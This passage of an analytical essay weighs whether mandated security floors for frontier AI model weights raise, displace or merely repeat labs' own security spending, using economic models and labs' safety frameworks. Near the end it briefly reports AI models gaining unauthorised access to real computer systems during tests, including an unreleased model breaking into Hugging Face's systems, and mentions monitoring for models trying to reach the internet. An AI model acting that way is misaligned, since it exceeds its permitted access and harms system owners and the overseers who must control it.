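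A floor that binds both labs would make both better off here, even if neither cares about the public. In the earlier example, by contrast, the lab lost 100 so that outsiders could gain 800. A lab that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma should want regulation, provided that its rivals cannot escape it.

If the 8 falls to 5.5, perhaps because customers distrust a careless lab, A does better by being secure when B is secure, with 6 against 5.5, but still prefers to be fast when B is fast. The labs could end up both secure or both fast, depending on what each expects of the other, and A should choose security only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B will. In this case a floor merely coordinates the labs by giving each one confidence that the other will be secure. Once they have that confidence, neither gains by cheating, so a credible industry agreement might achieve the same.

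Some labs have said that their security depends on what others do. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Anthropic made its Responsible Scaling Policy more conditional in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge covered safeguards in general, so dropping it is only indirect evidence about spending on weight security.

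Labs' statements that "we will if you will" don't show which game they are playing. Taken at face value, the statements describe the version with 5.5, because in the prisoner's dilemma a lab would stay fast even if its rival were secure. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe it will reciprocate. Still, the statements suggest that some labs would protect their weights better if they could count on others to do the same.

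Nevo considered labs' firm commitments modest, based on the documents then in force. For a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, DeepMind planned to reach SL2, which does not cover attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI's framework contained no concrete security measures or benchmarks for a model that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Labs may do more than these documents commit them to.

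Rivals' security also matters because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose two labs have equally good models, an attack on either has a 20 per cent chance of success, and a single thief goes after the easier target. If only one lab halves its risk, the thief attacks the other and the public is no safer. The risk of a theft falls to 10 per cent only if both labs halve theirs. This is an argument for a rule that covers every frontier lab.

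It also suggests how a floor could lead a lab to spend more than the law requires. In this version of the example, a theft again loses the lab 1,000, but only if the thief has not already stolen an equally good model from a careless rival. If the rival spends nothing on security and has a 40 per cent risk of theft, the lab gains less from its own security and spends about 55. A floor of 50 makes the rival spend enough to cut its risk to about 27 per cent. The first lab already meets the floor, but it now has more to lose from a theft, so it raises its spending to about 71. This result is purely theoretical, and nobody has shown that labs respond to one another in this way.

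Economists study a related problem using interdependent-security games, in which one user's protection also protects the others. Naghizadeh and Liu show how this leads to free-riding when everyone's risk depends on total spending. Suppose that four companies could each lose 1,000 and that total spending reduces their risk by the formula used above. Once one company has spent 100, any further spending would save a single company less than it costs, so the other three spend nothing, even though a total of 300 would be best for the group. This is hard to fix with voluntary schemes, because a company may do better by staying out and benefiting from the protection that others pay for. A mandate can fix it, but only if the authority can monitor the companies accurately and credibly threaten punishment.

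These games model connected users, such as people who can pass a computer virus to one another, rather than competitors racing to build a product. They fit labs only where labs share defences, for example when one lab pays to make a common supplier safer. When one company's protection instead harms its neighbours, companies tend to spend too much on security, as La (2017) notes in *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security*. For example, if all labs hardened their systems mainly to send thieves to their competitors, they might overspend from the industry's point of view. They could still spend too little from the public's, because no lab is counting the harm to people outside the industry.

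The most serious problem with the race argument is that a national floor binds only the labs in that country. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could slow even well-resourced American developers and give an advantage to competitors in countries such as China that may face no similar rules. In the payoff table, the secure labs would get 3 and a foreign lab would get 8.

Supporters can answer that a foreign competitor may also benefit from the theft. Suppose a lab is 12 months ahead, a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and a floor reduces the risk of theft from 20 to 10 per cent. The floor then saves an expected 1.2 months of lead, so it helps the lab stay ahead if it delays research by less than that. Stealing the weights alone would often erase less than the full lead, so the answer is convincing for measures that delay research by days or weeks, but much weaker for a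 measure as restrictive as SL5's isolated network.

### Security that customers cannot see

The careful lab gets only 3 in the payoff table partly because customers do not reward it for being careful. They might if they could tell which labs were secure. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada working paper by Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues (2022), examines what happens when customers can't tell.

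In their model, an attacker first decides whether a firm or its clients will bear the losses from a successful attack. The firms then choose how much to spend on security and what fee to charge, the clients choose a firm, and the attacker decides how much effort to make. The attack's probability of success is the attacker's effort divided by the sum of that effort and the firm's security. Unlike in the Gordon-Loeb model, the attacker responds to the defence.

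If clients cannot observe security, a firm that spends more on it can't charge more. The attacker knows this and targets only the clients, whose losses the firm does not bear. The firm then spends nothing on security, and every attack succeeds. If clients can observe security, they are willing to pay for it, and firms provide the efficient amount given how the attacker will respond.

Firms might instead buy a rating from an outside assessor to prove how secure they are. In the model's equilibrium no firm buys one, but having the option still leads firms to spend something on security, because the attacker shifts part of the losses onto them to keep them from advertising their security. The table applies the model's formulas to a simple case: each firm handles one unit of client value, security costs one per unit, the attacker can keep everything at risk, and a rating costs a third as much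 as the security it certifies.

| What clients know | Security spending per firm | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% |
| Nothing, but firms could buy a rating | 0.06 | 75% |
| Each firm's security, or a public floor set at the right level | 0.25 | 50% |

A security floor restores the efficient result because clients know that no firm can go below it. This works only if the regulator announces the floor, sets it at the right level and enforces it. The model also assumes that losses fall only on firms and their clients and that an attack on one firm does not spread to others. If clients can already observe security, the floor is either too low to matter or high enough to be wasteful. A rule that makes firms fully liable for their clients' losses works as well as a floor.

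The model suits some risks to AI labs better than others. A bank that runs its business on a lab's AI system would suffer if someone secretly altered the weights, and it can do little to check how well the lab guards them. The bank resembles the clients in the model, and a public floor could let the lab charge for protection it would otherwise skip. If someone steals the weights, though, most of the victims may be people who buy nothing from the lab. They could not reward a secure lab even if they knew how secure it was, so ratings and transparency would do little for them. Liability could in principle cover them, but it would be hard to prove what caused the harm and to collect the money.

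### What a government can supply

Some security measures are difficult for a lab to buy at any price. A lab can hire testers to attack its systems, but it can't hire an intelligence agency to do so. When it vets job applicants, employment law limits how far it may investigate, and it has no access to government files. If a government provides this kind of testing and vetting alongside a floor, each dollar the lab spends may protect more.

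Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity community between January and March 2025 about what would help. One need they identified was threat intelligence, or information about who is attacking and how. For instance, a briefing on whether a foreign state is targeting frontier labs would help executives decide how much to spend. In the example from the Gordon-Loeb model, suppose such a briefing persuades the lab that its risk without any protection is 90 per cent rather than 40. The lab then raises its spending from 100 to 200, though no law requires it. A reassuring briefing would lead the lab to spend less.

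In practice, this help often disappoints. Interviewees said that government information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that the number of agencies involved was confusing. One person from industry complained of getting too much technical detail that companies could collect themselves and too few assessments that could guide executives. The RAND researchers add that a security team with more information than it can process may miss what matters. They recommend starting with a discussion of what labs need, naming one lead agency, and giving clearances to vetted lab staff or releasing declassified summaries.

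They also recommend that the government help labs vet employees before and after hiring, as it already does for transport workers. Nevo suggests that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the Defense Department's vetting agency develop a screening process for people with access to sensitive AI systems. This might require exceptions to employment law, for which the rules on nuclear plants offer a precedent. A lab can't create these exceptions itself, however much it spends.

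Expert penetration testing, in which friendly attackers try to break in, is the clearest example of what labs cannot buy. Nevo argues that commercial testers can't replicate the techniques of the most advanced states, and proposes quarterly exercises led by the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. The testers would use deception, physical intrusion and software flaws unknown to the software's makers, and would sometimes start with an employee's credentials. The lab would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly, so a test would lead directly to more spending or better use of existing money.

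Beyond advice and testing, the essay calls for government research on tamper-resistant hardware and eventually for government-owned data centres at SL5, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state, and doubts that anyone will build one without government support. The aim is to have the tools ready if they become necessary, and the essay leaves open whether labs should have to use them.

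A lab may spend less on security when that spending becomes more productive. For example, if government help makes each dollar four times as effective, the lab's risk becomes 0.4/(1 + 0.04z). The lab's best choice is then to spend 75 instead of 100, and its risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

The result is different if the lab faces an intelligence agency against which its own spending achieves little. If the risk is 0.4/(1 + 0.0025z), even the first million reduces the lab's expected loss by no more than a million, so the lab spends nothing and accepts a 40 per cent risk. Government help that makes its money four times as effective raises its spending from zero to 100 million and halves the risk. Such help is therefore most likely to increase private spending at SL4 and SL5, where a lab may reasonably regard defence on its own as hopeless. At the lower levels, where ordinary commercial measures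 work, help is more likely to save the lab money.

Executives surveyed by Gordon and colleagues in 2015 said that such help, including technical assistance, information sharing and faster security clearances, did little to motivate their companies to spend more on security. They placed more value on cost sharing, grants and tax incentives. Most of these companies had less reason than a frontier lab to fear foreign intelligence services. Some labs have since asked for this kind of help. Anthropic, for example, has urged the US government to speed up clearances for AI staff. But a lab may want help because it makes protection cheaper, so asking for it doesn't show that the lab will spend more.

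A more basic objection is that the government could provide all of this without imposing a floor. Mitch and colleagues describe one such arrangement, where labs regulate themselves and cooperate with agencies voluntarily. It places little burden on industry, but they rate the security it achieves as low because it improves only certain areas, and only at the labs that take part.

Tying the help to a floor would stop labs from taking all of the benefit as savings. Suppose the law requires a risk of no more than 5 per cent. The lab in the main example would have to spend 700 to meet that floor without help, but only 175 with help that makes its money four times as effective. Its total expected cost would then be 225, compared with 300 if it had neither the help nor the floor. The lab would prefer the help alone, which would bring its total expected cost down to 175, but it still gains from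 the package. A government that offers the two together could therefore get the lab to spend 75 more than it chose on its own and cut the risk to a quarter of its original level, and the lab would have reason to accept. The calculation leaves out what the help costs taxpayers. It also assumes that the help would quadruple the value of the lab's money, which the complaints about threat intelligence give some reason to doubt.

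## The case that a floor displaces labs' own spending

A lab that has to spend more on the controls a floor requires can take the money from the rest of its security budget. Sceptics expect labs to do this, and if they are right, a floor could make the weights easier to steal. They can point to four causes. A lab may move money and staff to the measures that auditors check. It may do less because compliance protects it from blame. It may treat the legal minimum as enough, or leave defence against foreign states to the government.

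The case is mostly theoretical. The main models come from economists who studied firms in general, and neither they nor RAND measured displacement at an AI lab. Evidence from other industries was also thin in 2017, when Lee, in *Security Standardization for Social Welfare in the Presence of Unverifiable Control*, knew of few empirical studies of how security standards affect firms' investment.

### Money and staff move to what auditors can check

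An auditor can check whether a lab encrypts its weights, but can hardly check whether managers notice when an engineer becomes resentful. Lee similarly distinguishes regular outside reviews of a firewall's rules, which a regulator can verify, from a manager's diligence, which it can't. A lab that can be fined for missing encryption but not for inattentive managers has a reason to shift effort towards encryption.

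Suppose thieves can reach the weights through a lab's software or through its staff, and they choose whichever route is less protected. The lab spends 50 on each. A floor then requires it to spend 80 on software, where auditors can check the controls. The lab raises its total budget only from 100 to 110, so its spending on the staff route falls from 50 to 30. Although the lab spends more in total, thieves can now use a route that is less protected than either was before.

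In the previous section's examples, a lab that spent z had a theft risk of 0.4/(1 + 0.01z). If z is spending on the less protected route, the results are:

| | Software route | Staff route | Total spending | Risk of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 50 | 50 | 100 | 27% |
| Floor of 80, budget capped at 110 | 80 | 30 | 110 | 31% |
| Floor of 80, no cap | 80 | 80 | 160 | 22% |

The last row shows what the lab would do if it could spend freely. If a theft would cost it 1,125, its cheapest choice without a floor is to spend 50 on each route. To reduce its risk further, it would have to strengthen both routes, since thieves would use the one it neglected. Once the law makes it spend 80 on software, it can reduce the risk by spending more on staff alone, which halves the cost of extra protection. It therefore raises its staff spending to 80 as well. Total spending rises by 60, twice the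 mandated increase of 30, so the floor complements the lab's own spending.

Lee finds the same pattern in a model where a thief gets in by defeating either of two controls. When a standard forces the firm to spend more on the control that a regulator can verify, the firm also spends more on the other, because strengthening one control is worth more when the other is less likely to fail.

The displacement in the example therefore depends on the budget cap. Lack of money is unlikely to explain a cap at companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing a model. A shortage of experienced security engineers is a more plausible explanation, because a lab can't quickly hire people who understand both its systems and the methods of foreign intelligence services.

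*Compliance Cautions* (2020), a study of security standards, describes an organisation that assigned 10 per cent of its workforce solely to compliance. It also cites openings for compliance auditors at large American companies, paying $46,000 to $96,000. A lab could easily afford to hire separate staff at those salaries, but its engineers would still have to explain their systems to the auditors and produce evidence, which would leave them less time for other security work.

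A floor can shift a lab's attention even if it doesn't change the budget. Lee cites research by Miller and Tucker in which adopting encryption software led to more publicised data losses, because organisations became careless about other protections. He also cites accounting research by Ewert and Wagenhofer, who concluded that tighter standards reduce the manipulation of reported earnings but can lead executives to distort real business decisions instead.

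A floor can also affect decisions outside the security budget. Lam and Seifert (2023), in *Regulating Data Privacy and Cybersecurity*, model a firm that holds customers' data and decides both how well to protect the data and whether to share it with another company. A minimum security standard works well in some settings, but in others it leads the firm to share data when it would be better not to. A lab might similarly decide that better-protected weights are safe enough to place with more cloud providers. This is only an analogy, but the risk could rise this way without any cut in spending.

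A regulator can reduce the problem by including staff measures in the floor, as the EU's Code of Practice does with background checks and tests of staff integrity. An auditor can confirm that a lab ran a background check, but not that anyone considered the result carefully. Displacement does no harm if the displaced spending was wasteful.

### Compliance as a shield against blame

After a theft, a lab that has passed its audits can tell courts, customers and its own board that it did what the law required. If they accept this, the lab has less to lose from a theft and less reason to do more than the law requires. *Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2016) analyses this effect with a model in which a standard sets the minimum strength of one of a firm's two security controls and the firm chooses the strength of the other. The stronger the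 regulated control, the smaller the share of the damage the firm may have to bear after a breach.

An example with invented figures shows how the model works when a thief needs to defeat only one control. Let s be the probability that the regulated control holds and e the probability that the other one does. The thief fails only if both hold, which has a probability of s × e. A theft costs the lab 10, and the marginal cost of raising e is e/(1 − e), so near-perfect protection is extremely expensive. The lab improves the unregulated control until the marginal cost equals the benefit:

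e/(1 − e) = 10 × s × (1 − ks).

The number k measures how much relief compliance brings. When k is 0, the lab bears its full loss whatever it does. When k is 0.9 and s is 90 per cent, it bears 19 per cent of the loss.

| Standard for the regulated control | Share of the loss the lab bears | Chance that the other control holds | Chance that the thief fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, no relief | 100% | 90% | 81% |
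| 99%, no relief | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| 90%, with relief | 19% | 63% | 57% |
| 99%, with relief | 11% | 52% | 51% |

If both controls cost the same, the lab would choose 90 per cent for each without any standard or relief. If complying with a 90 per cent standard then brings relief, the lab lets the other control weaken, and the chance of stopping the thief falls from 81 to 57 per cent, even though the lab already met the standard. Tightening the standard to 99 per cent lowers that chance further, because the extra relief weakens the other control by more than the regulated one improves.

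The *Electronic Companion to "Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security"* proves that this reversal requires both large relief and an already high standard. In the example, k has to be above 0.8. With less relief, a higher standard always improves security, although the lab is still less secure than it would be at the same standard with no relief.

The conditions are different when the controls are layers and the thief has to defeat both. A stronger outer layer makes the inner one less necessary, so the lab spends less on it. Keep the same figures, with k at 0.9, but make the regulated layer five times as expensive as the other:

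| Chance that the regulated layer holds | Chance that the other layer holds | Chance that the thief succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 31% (the lab's own choice) | 83% | 11.5% |
| 60% | 65% | 14.1% |
| 90% | 16% | 8.4% |

Here the moderate standard does harm and the strict one helps. In general, a moderate standard can lower security in a layered system if the firm's own loss or its relief is large enough. Frontier labs have both arrangements, since software and staff are alternative routes to the weights, while RAND's higher security levels require several independent layers. A regulator who doesn't know which arrangement a rule will affect can't tell whether it is safer to set the standard too high or too low.

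These results apply to labs only to the extent that compliance relieves them of losses after a theft. Compliance cannot restore a lead that a rival has stolen, so it does not reduce a lab's commercial loss. It could reduce the damages a lab owes to outsiders, but that matters little to a lab that doubts anyone could trace the harm to it. Relief from blame may matter more, because an executive who would lose her job over a theft at a non-compliant lab might keep it at a compliant one, even if the company's loss is the same.

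Lee and colleagues find that when the regulator sets the best available standard, security and social welfare are both higher if the firm bears a larger share of the damage and liability. They do not conclude that governments should avoid standards, but their finding is an argument against giving labs immunity in return for compliance.

### Combining a standard with liability

Lam (2016), in *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, explains how a standard and liability can support each other. In her model, a software company can prevent attacks, for example with better authentication, and can try to find bugs before hackers do. When it finds one, it tells its users, who can protect themselves at some cost. A regulator can check the company's preventive measures against known weaknesses, but cannot easily monitor the search for unknown ones. The standard therefore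 covers only prevention, and liability has to encourage the search for bugs.

Full liability doesn't solve the problem, because a company liable for all the damage still doesn't pay for users' patching. Suppose a user loses 100 if hackers find a bug first. If the company finds it first, the user spends 30 on installing a patch and loses only 20. Society then gains 50, but the company gains 80. The company therefore spends too much on finding bugs and too little on prevention, and it may release a less secure product because it can repair it later.

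If the company instead pays a fine equal to 62.5 per cent of the damage, it gains 50 from finding the bug, the same as society. The smaller fine also gives it less reason to prevent attacks, so the regulator needs a standard to keep prevention at the right level. In Lam's model, combining an optimal standard with partial liability makes the company and its users invest efficiently. In an earlier version of the work, *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (2015), Lam finds that an optimal standard with full liability is still inefficient.

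Her reason for making liability partial fits stolen weights poorly. It depends on users being able to limit the damage at their own expense, and nobody can patch a copy in a thief's possession. Potential victims could take some precautions, such as fixing their own software before someone uses the stolen model to attack it, but only if they know about the theft. The case for using two instruments applies more widely. If a floor covers only what auditors can see, liability for the consequences gives the lab a reason to protect the rest, provided courts can enforce it.

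### When the minimum becomes the target

Labs that already exceed a security floor might cut back to it, though in the simplest models they don't. Lee, for example, finds that a standard has no effect on a firm's spending if it is below the level the firm would choose itself. The lab chose the higher level for its own reasons, and a rule it already satisfies doesn't change them. Anyone who expects labs to cut back therefore has to explain why those reasons would weaken.

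A floor might displace labs' own spending if every lab that meets it is exempt from damages. In the previous section, a lab that expected to pay 3,000 million in damages on top of its own loss of 1,000 million spent 300 million on security. Suppose the government sets a floor of 200 million and exempts compliant labs from damages. The lab would spend only 100 million to protect against its own loss, so it spends just the required 200 million. Its risk of theft rises from 10 to 13 per cent. Without the exemption, the same floor would leave its spending at 300 million.

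A floor could also reduce the pressure customers put on labs to spend more on security. A bank that used to question labs closely about security might stop once it sees a certificate of compliance, and a lab would then no longer win business by exceeding the floor. This applies only to labs whose customers could tell better security from worse before the floor existed.

A floor might also give executives a convenient answer to how much they should spend on security. Nobody knows exactly how much a lab should spend against an attacker it has never seen, and a security chief who asks for more than the legal minimum has to explain why that minimum is too low. Spending would probably grow more slowly rather than fall. For example, a lab that would have progressed from SL3 to SL4 might stay at SL3.

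Even if careful labs cut back, the public may be better off with a floor. Suppose that, alongside the lab that cut its spending from 300 to 200, a second lab spent 100 before the floor and had a 20 per cent risk of theft. The floor raises the second lab's spending to 200, so the two labs still spend 400 in total, but each now has a 13 per cent risk. If thieves attack both labs independently, the chance that at least one loses its weights falls from 28 to 25 per cent. If a single thief attacks the easier target, the chance of theft falls from 20 to 13 per cent. This helps only if the two models are about equally dangerous. If the careful lab's model is much more capable, that lab's lower spending could matter more than the other lab's improvement.

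The American state laws give labs a different reason to cut back. Because these laws penalise broken promises, a lab reduces its legal risk by promising less. It may keep all its existing security measures, but it can later drop any it hasn't promised without violating the law, and an Illinois auditor may never check them.

### Leaving foreign states to the government

A lab may regard an attack by a foreign intelligence service as the government's problem, much as a shop doesn't prepare for an invasion. A floor could encourage this view. For example, the EU Code's list of attackers that labs must defend against omits states, and a lab might take this as a sign that defending against them is someone else's responsibility.

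A lab may hold back on security spending even if the government has promised nothing. Suppose a secure data centre would cost a lab 500 million and save it 600 million in expected losses from theft. The lab would build it. Now suppose the lab thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the government will soon provide equivalent protection for free. If the government did, the lab's own data centre would save it nothing, so the expected saving falls to 420 million, which is less than the cost, and the lab waits. If the help never arrives, the lab has neither its own protection nor the government's. With these figures, the lab won't build if it thinks the chance of help is above one in six.

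Lam and Seifert find a related effect when customers can limit the damage from a cyberattack themselves: the firm that holds their data invests less in security, and society may be worse off. An intelligence agency can do far more than a customer, but in both cases the firm has less reason to protect itself if someone else will do part of the work.

The argument assumes that the lab would otherwise have spent something on defending against states, because a lab that thinks its own efforts are hopeless has no such spending to displace. RAND gives labs some reason to seek government help at the top two security levels, because it says a few of the measures for protecting research knowledge might be impossible without it. It also advises labs that may need those levels to start planning buildings, staff vetting and supply chains now, because they take years to prepare. A lab that relies on future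 help would probably postpone these preparations first, and its current budget might look unchanged.

### Knowledge that a floor for weights leaves out

A floor that covers only weights could also draw effort away from protecting a lab's research methods, which RAND calls "algorithmic insights" in its July 2026 report. These include ways of designing a model, training it more efficiently or making it cheaper to run. A researcher could reveal a valuable one in a short conversation at a conference, which limits on the servers' outgoing data would not prevent.

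RAND consulted 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in May 2025. The experts consistently ranked human sources, including employees who talk too freely, as the most important threat. RAND also concluded that even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

Insights can be worth more than a single model's weights because a thief can use them to build several generations of models. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who obtained a year of another lab's improvements could do almost three times as much with the same computers. The thief would still need data, engineers and many chips, so the theft would be most useful to a well-funded company or a powerful state.

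Much of the spending on weights also protects insights. RAND lists 44 ways to steal insights, and 38 of them come from its earlier list for weights. A lab that fixes its software, manages passwords properly and vets its staff makes both harder to steal. RAND's levels for insights build on its levels for weights, and the lowest adds only a few measures, such as software that detects intruders on important computers. A floor at SL1 or SL2 would therefore probably make insights more secure, even if the law never mentioned them.

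The six additional methods of attack need more specific defences. They include persuading staff to reveal what they know, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. At its third level for insights, RAND recommends dividing sensitive research into compartments, so that employees see only what they need for their work. A lab may postpone this if its security staff are busy meeting a strict floor for weights, or if its managers feel that researchers have already accepted enough restrictions. If the weights become harder to steal, thieves may also turn to the insights.

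Protecting weights better than insights would not prove that a floor had displaced a lab's own spending. RAND says a lab might reasonably keep its weights at RAND's fourth security level and its insights at the second if the lab thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

A floor that also covered insights would be harder to audit. An auditor can check a register of every copy of the weights, but not every conversation in which a researcher might mention a training method. The government would also have to decide which insights to cover, since some would do more good if the lab published them. RAND takes no position on which ones a lab should keep secret.

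## The case that a floor repeats what labs already do

A floor cannot displace anything at a lab that already meets it. Some critics think the leading labs already do, because governments have mostly written down what these companies were doing anyway. On this view, the rules barely change how the labs protect their weights and give them more paperwork. The overlap is partly deliberate. The labs' voluntary safety frameworks served as a foundation for regulation, including California's, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

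### What the labs promise

Anthropic tightened its security before any of the laws described earlier applied. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called ASL-3. It had started preparing them before any of its models needed them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). According to a summary of Anthropic's policy at the time, ASL-3's security measures were meant to stop non-state attackers from stealing the weights, so they did not cover foreign intelligence services.

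The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving these protections. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly SL4 for models that could replace the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate AI research, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow this recommendation alone.

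Anthropic has more ambitious goals in a public roadmap, but says they are not hard commitments. By July 2027 it wants to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. It also planned to test how its staff would work under extreme security, including on isolated networks like those in the SL5 draft. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of this test from May to September to free resources for ordinary hardening, and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such security would reduce productivity, but they lacked physical security of the same standard. A floor at SL5 would therefore go well beyond what Anthropic does now.

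OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists the company's main security measures. The company encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, screens and trains staff, and looks for unusual activity by insiders. It aligns its security programme with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It also undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a given period. A payroll company could meet both standards, and neither establishes whether a criminal gang could copy a model's weights. The framework's security chapter doesn't name a RAND level or the attackers that OpenAI's defences should stop.

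OpenAI also has an older voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches "Critical" capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. A critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's principles were too general for anyone to work out a security level from them. The company was rewriting the policy in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

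Google DeepMind ties its commitments to RAND's scale. In April 2026 it published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which raised the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. SL3 should stop roughly the same attackers, though the company doesn't necessarily take every SL3 measure. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the previous version reserved SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams.

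Google DeepMind's change shows why it is hard to prove that a floor merely repeats existing practice. The company may have raised its standard for its own reasons, or because signatories to the EU's Code are expected to plan for similar attackers. If the Code was the reason, regulation caused the current overlap between the floor and what labs do.

Meta has only recently had a leading closed model to protect. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is proprietary, unlike Meta's openly published Llama models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta announced a new safety framework the same day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) later concluded that Meta's safeguards made the model safe enough to release in the company's own products. That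 conclusion doesn't show how hard the weights are to steal. xAI has a framework too, but having one is equally weak evidence of security.

### How firm the promises are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

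These scores cover risk management as a whole, so they don't measure how well a lab protects its weights. In the category that includes defences against theft, the median was 21 per cent. The researchers scored what companies had promised in writing and caution that practice may differ. They found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. A floor with specific requirements would therefore demand more than most labs have promised, though some labs might already meet it in practice.

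Several of the frameworks have changed since the evaluation. Anthropic introduced a new policy in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. Google DeepMind and Meta updated theirs in April, and OpenAI added its new framework in May. Google DeepMind raised its standard for weight security, while Anthropic stopped promising to keep its models' risks acceptable regardless of what other developers did.

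### How secure the weights are in practice

Labs may do more than they promise. The table compares some of the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI have described.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Fewer people and automated accounts with standing access | Multifactor authentication and approval by more than one person |
| Data leaving the systems | Computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default | Restricted outgoing traffic and rate-limited interfaces |
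| Isolation | Tighter isolation of running programs | Models run in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments |
| Outside checks | A roughly yearly review of whether the company followed its own procedures | ISO 27001 certification, SOC 2 audits and simulated attacks |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, says some of Anthropic's measures resemble those at SL4. The company allows only approved programs to run and limits how quickly data can leave. But it enforces that limit through the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware to enforce it.

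Outsiders' estimates of the labs' overall security level are fairly consistent. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, and the Financial Times' two unnamed sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 that December.

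None of these estimates comes from a published audit. Thiergart described hers as a personal assessment, and the essay doesn't explain the basis for its conclusion. Both predate RAND's list of 262 controls for SL3, so neither could be based on checking labs against that list. If the estimates are right, a floor at SL3 would require little of the leading labs. It might still be expensive for a lab just below SL3 if the missing controls are the ones it has put off because they slow research.

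Anthropic also had several lapses in early 2026. In March it accidentally revealed information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model, and then exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April it learned from an outside tip that contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mythos Preview had been accessible this way for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. These lapses show that a well-funded lab can make basic mistakes, though not that a thief could have copied the weights.

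### What made labs spend more

Figures on security spending are scarce, but in August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each described a large increase in effort. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push that began in early April. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also switched to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

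If all 150 engineers spent three months on this, the work took about 37 engineer-years. At an assumed $1 million per engineer-year, it would cost about $37 million, not counting the cost of delayed products. Only part of that sum would count as spending on weight security, since the engineers also worked on reliability and privacy.

Anthropic said it made the push because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company's own use of AI agents had outgrown its monitoring, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. It didn't mention a legal requirement. The push also came before Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

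Anthropic drew its extra staff from product development, so a floor need not displace other security work, at least for a few months, even if security engineers are scarce. Engineers without security experience could do some of the work, but probably not all of it.

After testing its upcoming model Astra, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it promised stronger encryption and protection for weights, isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

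OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the stricter standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated that monitoring its models used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

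OpenAI did not publish a dollar figure, and the 20 per cent does not measure spending on weight security. The monitoring is mainly meant to detect dangerous behaviour by the models. Other measures also help protect the weights. For example, blocking outgoing traffic hinders a thief copying the weights as well as a model trying to reach the internet.

Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened security without citing a legal duty, which supports the view that leading labs don't need a floor to make them spend. But their voluntary efforts had gaps. Anthropic admitted that its spring campaign had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence there. OpenAI extended its monitoring to more kinds of work only after the Hugging Face incident.

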